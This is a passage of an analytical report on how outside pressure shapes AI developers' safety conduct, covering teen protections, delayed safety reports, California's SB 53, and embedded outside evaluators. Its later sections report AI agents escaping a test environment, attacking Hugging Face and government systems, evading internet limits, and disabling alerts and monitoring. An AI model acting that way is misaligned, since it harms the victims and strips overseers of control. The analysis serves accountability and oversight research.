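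OpenAI accepts that the system makes mistakes, and it has to choose between missing more minors and wrongly restricting more adults. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and that the system recognises 90 per cent of them but mistakes 5 per cent of adults for minors. It would miss 10 minors and restrict 45 adults, who would then have to prove their age with a photograph or an identity document. A stricter system would miss fewer minors but annoy more paying adults.

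CCDH's test is the only one of these that compared an older model with a newer one, and the newer one did worse. It did not compare ChatGPT before and after the protections for teenagers were introduced. CCDH tested the models through OpenAI's interface for software developers, which lacks some of the app's safeguards. OpenAI objected that the test missed these safeguards and several improvements from early October. The objection is fair, but the result still suggests that a newer model isn't automatically safer for a vulnerable user.

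All three tests came before age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, Diario TI wrote that there was still too little independent evidence to say how much such measures reduce the risks. It added that either a parent or a teenager can unlink their accounts. To find out whether harmful replies have become less common, testers would have to repeat the same conversations, including long ones, on teenage accounts at regular intervals.

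Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI launched parental controls. His parents are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT knew his age, that he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that OpenAI never alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). No court has tested these claims. The report doesn't say whether the parents had linked their account to his. OpenAI sends alerts only to parents who have done so, and if these parents hadn't, they may not have known that the alerts existed. The family wants the courts to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe.

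### What settlements and sealed files hide

Character.AI and Google did not disclose the terms of their settlements with the families in January 2026, and the court filings contain no admission of liability, as Nolan reported. Lawyers for the families and Character.AI declined to comment. The public therefore doesn't know how much either company paid, or whether they promised anything about their products, such as that Character.AI would keep its ban on chats with minors. By contrast, California's agreement with OpenAI on its corporate structure is public, so anyone can compare its terms with what the company has done.

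The settlements also ended the first cases before a jury could decide whether a chatbot had contributed to a child's death. No appeals court will now review Conway's treatment of chatbot output in Garcia's case. Internal emails and test results that the families' lawyers had obtained or would have obtained may never become public.

Families can have good reasons to settle anyway. A trial takes years, and the company's lawyers will look for other explanations of a child's death. In the Raine case, OpenAI's lawyers asked for footage of Adam's memorial services and a list of who attended. A confidential settlement can also protect a grieving family's privacy, even though it hides the company's conduct.

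States have less reason to keep quiet. Kentucky sued Character.AI in the same month as the settlements, and in October 2026 an unredacted filing in its case revealed further allegations that chatbots had encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting. No court has established whether these allegations are true. After the company filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect consumers' data in any sale, which could include teenage users' private conversations with the chatbots.

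Much of the evidence can stay sealed even in a case that hasn't settled. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI wants to keep the shooter's whole ChatGPT history secret, arguing that publication could harm a police investigation. British Columbia's government and the local school district, both plaintiffs, replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, has asked the judge to open the records, and she will hear its request on 17 December, according to Infobae.

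## Safety reports published late and the record of later releases

Anyone can check whether and when a developer has posted a safety report, whereas court files on chatbots can stay sealed for years. In spring 2025, journalists noticed that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, without a safety report. Critics accused OpenAI, Meta and xAI of similar lapses the same year. Publishing a report is much less of a burden than delaying a launch, so if research on other industries is a good guide, one would expect developers to have yielded to this criticism fairly readily.

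### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to August 2025

Google had promised at the White House in 2023, and again at Seoul in 2024, to publish such reports. Between those promises, it had also agreed to follow a voluntary G7 code under which developers report publicly on what their advanced systems can and can't do. Nolan and Kahn (2025) describe these commitments in their Fortune article, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The table combines their dates with those in TIME and in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, the activist group that organised the parliamentarians' letter.

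| Date (2025) | What outsiders did | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | | Released the model to the public as "experimental", with no safety report |
| 2 April | Fortune asked about the report | Said that one was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | The news site TechCrunch pursued the same question | Said it would publish a model card at the production launch |
| 9 April | Fortune reported that the card was missing | |
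| 16 April | | Published a short model card that mentioned no outside testing |
| 28 April | | Replaced it with a 17-page version that gave details of particular tests and mentioned unnamed outside testers |
| Late June | | Published a longer technical report |
| 29 August | PauseAI's British branch released a letter from 60 parliamentarians | Denied breaking its commitments and named three outside testers |

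Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages in the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while TIME counted eight. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". It lacked, for example, red-teaming results, which show how a model responds when testers try to trick it into giving dangerous instructions. Bankston suspected that Google either hadn't finished its tests before the release or was withholding the results. In the 28 April version, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous advances in areas such as hacking.

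Criticism may have led Google to publish the first card earlier than planned, but the only evidence is the timing. A week before Fortune published its article, Google told the magazine that a report was coming. The day after that statement, Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, linked the card's release to the production launch, yet Google published it while the model was still a "preview", which suggests that the company hurried. But according to PauseAI's timeline, the preview version became available on the same day as the card, so Google may have always planned to publish at that stage. The longer version is more likely to have been a response to critics. Google had said that fuller details would come with the final model, but it supplied some of them within two weeks of the complaints that they were missing.

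### The argument over "deployment"

Google called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate". Its defence depended on what counts as releasing a model. Doshi said that in an experimental release, Google makes a model available in a limited way, collects feedback and improves it, and that it publishes the results of safety tests it has already run when the production version launches. A company that revises a model every few weeks has some reason to wait, because a report on an early version soon goes out of date.

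But days before Doshi spoke, Google had given the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. If a company can call such a wide release an experiment, it can decide for itself when its promise takes effect, and most of its users may have the model before a report is due. By Doshi's account, the tests were already complete, so Google only had to write them up. The White House promise is also harder to avoid this way than the Seoul one, because it applied to major public releases and Gemini 2.5 Pro was plainly public.

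To close this gap, the parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a set timetable for every release. They also asked it to name the government agencies and other outside parties that had tested each model, and to give the dates of the tests. In the reply quoted by Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Google said that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its commitments, but it did not accept any of the three demands.

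The signatories had little leverage over Google. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the Bishop of Oxford, but the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI to stay closer to the Trump administration. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London, and that the group was also worried about other companies. He wanted regulation to replace voluntary promises, so a refusal from Google also helped his case.

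### When the British government got access

The publicity around the letter led Google to disclose more about the model's outside testing. In April, Google had not answered Fortune's questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, or its American counterpart had examined the model. In August, a spokesperson told TIME that Google had shared the model with the UK institute, but only after its release on 25 March. Google also named three other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It gave this information to TIME about five months after the release and did not add the names to the model card.

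Because of the date of access, the institute's findings can't have influenced Google's decision to release the model in March. Google's general statement that its models undergo checks "by UK AISI and other third-party testers" was true but left out that date. Whether the test counts as a check before deployment again depends on what deployment means. If it means the production launch, the institute may have had the model beforehand, in which case the test would count.

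PauseAI argued that Google had violated the spirit of the first Seoul commitment, on assessing risks before deployment, and the letter of the eighth, on explaining "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part. The second charge is much stronger. Under the first commitment, companies should consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", which leaves them a lot of room. But Google could have met the eighth by writing one sentence, even if only to say that no government had tested the model yet.

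### GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would withhold a model. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

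The White House promise covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so whether this broke it depends on which models are used for comparison. If they are the models of July 2023, the promise almost certainly covered GPT-4.1. If they are the models on the market when each new one is released, OpenAI's reason holds, but a developer then has to report only on its best model and may say nothing about a cheaper one that far more people use.

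Meta published a model card for Llama 4 that month. Fortune's reporters found it about as brief as Google's, and safety researchers criticised it, but the articles include no explanation from Meta. xAI launched Grok 4 in July, and TIME reported on 29 August that the company had not yet released a safety report for it. TIME's article included no explanation from xAI.

### Did reports arrive sooner?

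The table compares eight releases. Deep Research is an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports.

| Developer and release | Public release | First safety document | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Deep Research | February 2025 | Three weeks later | 22 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | April 2025 | By 9 April 2025 | Under 9 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | No report |
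| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | At release | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 29 August 2025, according to TIME | At least 29 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | At release | 0 |

OpenAI's delay in publishing safety reports fell from 22 days to none, but this probably overstates the improvement. TIME treated Deep Research as an exception among OpenAI's recent launches, so the company may have returned to its usual practice. An average delay would also leave out GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI published no report, and so make the company's record look better than it was. The comparison includes no releases by Google, Meta or xAI after July 2025, so it can't show whether those companies now publish their reports sooner.

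The figures depend on the definition of release as well. If the clock starts at the production launch, Google published its card early.

### Publicity and law

While critics were pressing for reports, California passed SB 53. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish a report that includes the results of safety assessments before they deploy a new frontier model, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The maximum fine of $1 million is trivial for a company like Google, but publishing a report on time also costs very little.

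The dates roughly separate the effects of publicity from those of law. OpenAI published its report on o3 and o4-mini four months before the EU's duties applied and more than eight months before California's did. Google had already published its card, the longer version and the technical report by the end of June 2025. Publicity or the companies' own plans must explain these publications, unless the companies were preparing for laws they expected. By February 2026 OpenAI had a legal duty to publish a report on GPT-5.3-Codex, so its doing so on time is poor evidence that it was listening to critics.

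The argument over experimental releases may come back under SB 53. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* advises companies' lawyers to identify every use of a model that might count as "deployment", which suggests that it is still unclear what the term covers.

SB 53 also does little about outside testing. It omits the third-party audits included in an earlier California bill, which Newsom vetoed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53's author, Wiener, predicted that audits could return under the next governor.

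The EU code is stricter on this point. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for the most serious risks, unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. If these terms had bound Google in March 2025, it would have needed a better reason for going ahead without the institute's test, or would have had to point to the work of its other testers. But since much of the code's paperwork goes only to the AI Office, the public may still not learn who tested a model or what they found.

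### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not following its own safety framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Nolan (2026) reported the complaint five days later in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

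The group argues that OpenAI broke SB 53, which obliges a developer to follow the framework it has published. According to the group, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models at this level, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group says OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

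OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the report published with the model, OpenAI said the safeguards are necessary only when a High cyber risk comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged from substitute tests and its own experts' opinion that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

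The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. This casts doubt on OpenAI's judgment, but a high benchmark score doesn't prove long-range autonomy. The group also argued, more convincingly, that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

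OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity even though, according to its system card, it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. It had a similar doubt about autonomy but assumed that the model fell short.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the publication rules, so The Midas Project can't bring a case itself, though it could under tripartism.

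In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) recalled the dispute because experts were again questioning whether the company had used the same safeguard. The attack makes the group's concern look more serious, but it doesn't show what OpenAI's framework required in February. In October, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law. It didn't mention the Midas Project's complaint.

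Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the attack, relying on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also accused the company of a "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court may therefore examine what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards, but under older and broader laws than the one legislators wrote for that purpose.

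### What the transparency indices found

A safety report can be published on time and still tell readers little, and two outside groups grade what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, computing power, models and users. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade companies' safety practices. The table compares its *AI Safety Index* (2025) with the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

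| Developer | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 (points out of 100) | Safety index, July 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 | Grade for information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | 2.64 | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | −14 | 2.10 | 2.28 | B− |
| Google | −6 | 1.76 | 2.01 | B− |
| Meta | −29 | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | First scored in 2025, at 14 | 1.23 | 0.65 | D |

OpenAI, Google and Meta scored lower on the transparency index and higher on the institute's index. These results can both be right, because the indexes cover different periods and the transparency index covers much besides safety, such as training data and energy use. Neither index measures change precisely. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of their questions in 2025 and added companies that scored badly, which explains part of the fall in the average from 58 to 40. The institute also changed its indicators,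 and its grades are the judgments of seven reviewers, several of whom are prominent critics of the industry.

Wan and colleagues found that what companies publish about safety testing usually covers a wide range of evaluations but often gives too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. Only some companies let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, and a model that has already seen the answers will look more capable, or safer, than it is. The institute's reviewers thought OpenAI had become the strongest of the nine companies on risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers, but they still gave it only a C+ in that area.

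The transparency index is also a case of outside pressure, and its earlier edition, from 2024, is better evidence of influence than the press coverage of Gemini. The researchers asked companies to submit reports answering their questions. Fourteen did, and on average they made new information public on 16.6 of the 100 points. The companies wrote these reports for the index, so the researchers deserve much of the credit for the disclosures.

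Much of the gain didn't last. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the thirteen companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed a year earlier. Even AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the three top scorers of 2025, no longer revealed the computing power and energy it used for training. The five best-known American companies in the index apart from xAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

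Developers have put more effort into documents that the law requires. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if a model came close to a dangerous level. SB 53 doesn't prevent such changes, because it lets a developer rewrite its framework.

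## Investigations of OpenAI's agents that attacked outside systems

Developers usually publish a safety report when they release a model, but a model can do damage before then. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Hundreds of agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. One of the models behind the attack was more capable than any OpenAI had released.

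### Who discovered the attacks

Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The California Department of Justice notes in its later complaint that OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

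OpenAI's claim is easier to believe because it is embarrassing, but it also helps the company answer a worse charge, that it knew its agents were out of control and carried on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded in August that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. OpenAI may not have known about this attack, but it had good reason to expect trouble.

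Employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier, but the public learned of the problem from the victim. In many of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, it came to light through an employee or a journalist.

Outside investigators then supplied much of what the public knows about the attack's scale. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt examined the incident at OpenAI's offices, at first for two days and eventually for six, according to Mother Jones. Their August report found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers, so some details may need correcting.

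Hugging Face had the skill to notice and reconstruct an intrusion, but other victims may depend on OpenAI to tell them. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Australian case involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The complaint also lists attacks on foreign government health databases among those that OpenAI and others identified only after the Hugging Face attack. If the Australian intrusion was one of these, weeks probably passed before OpenAI could have warned anyone there. Without a warning, officials had no particular reason to look for the intrusion or to tell people that their data might be at risk.

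### How OpenAI responded

In the months after the attack, OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the first pause, and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported the second. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the decision to shelve the model, as Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described.

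| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | What best explains it |
|---|---|---|
| August | Announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | The attack, which Hugging Face had brought to light |
| September | Created a framework for identifying and disclosing misbehaviour by agents | The incidents and outside scrutiny |
| Late September | Paused other training and testing of its most capable models with tools | A new incident on 20 September, in which an agent got round limits on internet access |
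| Late September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| From July | Strengthened its monitoring of agents | The attack, its own review and faults that outside reviewers found |

Outsiders seldom obtain decisions as costly as the pauses and the shelved release, and there is little evidence that they obtained these. Activists had been calling for pauses for years, but there is no public record of anyone asking OpenAI for these particular ones, so they don't clearly count as concessions. In the August case, Hugging Face provided information rather than making a demand. By OpenAI's own account, the company would otherwise have taken longer to learn that it had anything to fix.

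OpenAI's own safety rules are a better explanation for the shelved release, since the company ran the tests that the model failed. Outside pressure may have made managers more cautious about the results. By late September another attack would have harmed OpenAI far more than the first, because senators and regulators were already investigating. But this is a guess about motives, and a developer that takes its own tests seriously would have had reason to hold the model back without outside pressure.

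Outsiders probably had more influence on the disclosure framework, because it concerns what OpenAI tells other people. The Associated Press reported that when California sued, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri cited the framework as evidence that the company was dealing with the problem. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research to examine its monitoring system that summer and says it has fixed the weaknesses they found, though the two had not verified the fixes, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

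### The promise of access like an employee's

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that safety work needed time to catch up with what models can do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposals. Each developer would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries.

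Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. Amodei promised evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems", according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). They would check whether the company kept to its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Permanent access matters because evaluators can notice changes, such as a team quietly stopping a test, that they could miss on a week-long visit the company had prepared for.

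Sam Altman called it a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same," according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. He described the access as "employee-like" but did not repeat the word "permanent".

Amodei said he had changed his position because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, may also have influenced him. Three days earlier, Coxon had announced that he had quit Anthropic, and he had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His posts may have affected when Amodei published, but three days is a short time to change a company's policy, and the timing is the best evidence of any influence. Altman's promise is easier to explain, because a competitor had just made a specific offer in public, and refusing to match it would have looked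 bad for a company whose agents had attacked someone else's systems two months before.

The US government then obtained a weaker promise from more companies. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is not binding, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reported. It gave OpenAI a second standard that is easier to meet than Altman's, because a company can hire an auditor without treating the auditor like an employee.

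### What Anthropic has delivered

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings but could demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR could question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

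Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. The day before the announcement, METR published its own terms, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic's terms on redactions match part of that list, so METR's bargaining probably improved them. The press report may have helped, though the talks seem to have been progressing already.

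Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The update also names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. SecureBio is at the lowest level, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

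The first results came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, especially for a report about speeding up AI research. But readers can't check METR's reasoning, and much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations. METR was able to list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

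Anthropic has therefore kept most of its promise on access, but the public learns less of what evaluators find than the phrase "employee-level" might suggest. Anthropic itself also chose METR, and experts told Reuters that letting companies choose their own evaluators casts doubt on the evaluators' independence. A company may not invite back an evaluator that is too critical.

### OpenAI's pilot

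OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations are taking part. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and correct training.

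The table compares the two clearest sets of terms at OpenAI with METR's terms at Anthropic. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Mother Jones and thezvi.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
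| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | A fixed list of models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR may question them publicly | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | Non-public information; Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions |
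| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports; Apollo can't use what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Results on released models only |

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. The biggest difference is whom evaluators can talk to and what they can read. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious complaint about managers is unlikely to want that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages on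 Slack.

Slack messages would show evaluators what staff tell one another when no evaluator is present. They would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where one of the main questions was who had noticed the earlier warning signs and what they did about them. Formal documents record what a company decided but often leave out the objections.

The ban on publishing results about internal models has a similar effect. OpenAI may have good commercial reasons for it, since such results could reveal what the company is working on. But OpenAI had not released the most capable model involved in the July attack, so such a ban would have covered much of the evidence. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, whose powers OpenAI guaranteed in its 2025 memorandum with California. The committee can therefore act on findings that the public will not see.

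METR's assignment is also narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour it had proposed, which would have included analysis of internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive", as thezvi points out. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, wider study of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on what it will cover.

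Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it will do little to help outsiders hold OpenAI accountable.

None of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Amodei had put that first among the evaluators' tasks, and Altman had promised to do the same. The omission is more serious than the missing Slack access, because the Hugging Face attack raised this question. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to contain its agents, and the company did not react to the first signs that they were getting out.

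#### Why OpenAI offered less

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such outside assessments and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to confirm with OpenAI what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. AI companies worry that evaluators may pass secrets to competitors, which is a fair concern when METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

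These reasons justify some of the limits. A company might sensibly start with a short trial, and Transluce intends, by agreement with OpenAI, to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publicly report which of its requests OpenAI refused, including any future refusals.

Fear of leaks is a weaker explanation for the narrow subject matter. Evaluators could check whether OpenAI ran a required safety test without learning how to build a better model. Anthropic has the same competitors to worry about, but it gave METR wider access a month earlier.

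Two of the safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in October added to the criticism. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that no colleague could explain why they had to, given what Altman had already promised. If he is right, OpenAI had started to narrow the promise within three weeks. Tomek Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Both men have a dispute with the company, but comparing the published terms with Altman's words leads to much the same conclusion.

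According to thezvi, OpenAI described the pilot as supporting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Thezvi thought the pilot might well satisfy the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* took the reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. That goes too far, because a company can mention a promise that wasn't its reason for acting. Thezvi's view that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything is also too strong, since Altman had made a public promise, a competitor had largely kept the same one, and California was investigating.

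California's lawsuit can't explain the pilot. Both became public on 16 November, but Transluce's announcement is dated 13 November, and the negotiations had been going on since at least the start of October. Most likely, Anthropic's pledge and the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to admit evaluators, and OpenAI then used its stronger bargaining position to set the terms. The evaluators had no legal right to access, so they would have lost it if they had refused the terms.

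### Lawsuits and government inquiries

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California court in late September. LASST argued that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and that the company had "straightforwardly violated California law", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. A nonprofit may have trouble showing that an attack on another company gives it a right to sue. Under tripartism it would have that right, but in practice such groups often have to hope that a public official also brings a case.

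Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of the month, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, which would mean the attack did not prompt it.

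California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went furthest, serving OpenAI with a subpoena in October and suing its foundation and its company on 16 November. LASST, a nonprofit, had already sued over the same attack, but Bonta had many other reasons to act, and no public evidence shows that LASST influenced him.

#### More than 80 losses of control

California's complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR noted that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Because the number comes from OpenAI itself, it is strong evidence that there were many incidents, but how serious they were is less clear. IBTimes UK cautioned that the cases are self-reported and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

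If the state is right, some of the incidents were clearly serious. Bonta alleges that agents attacked databases of widely used code and compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they gained administrator control of critical systems. He also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

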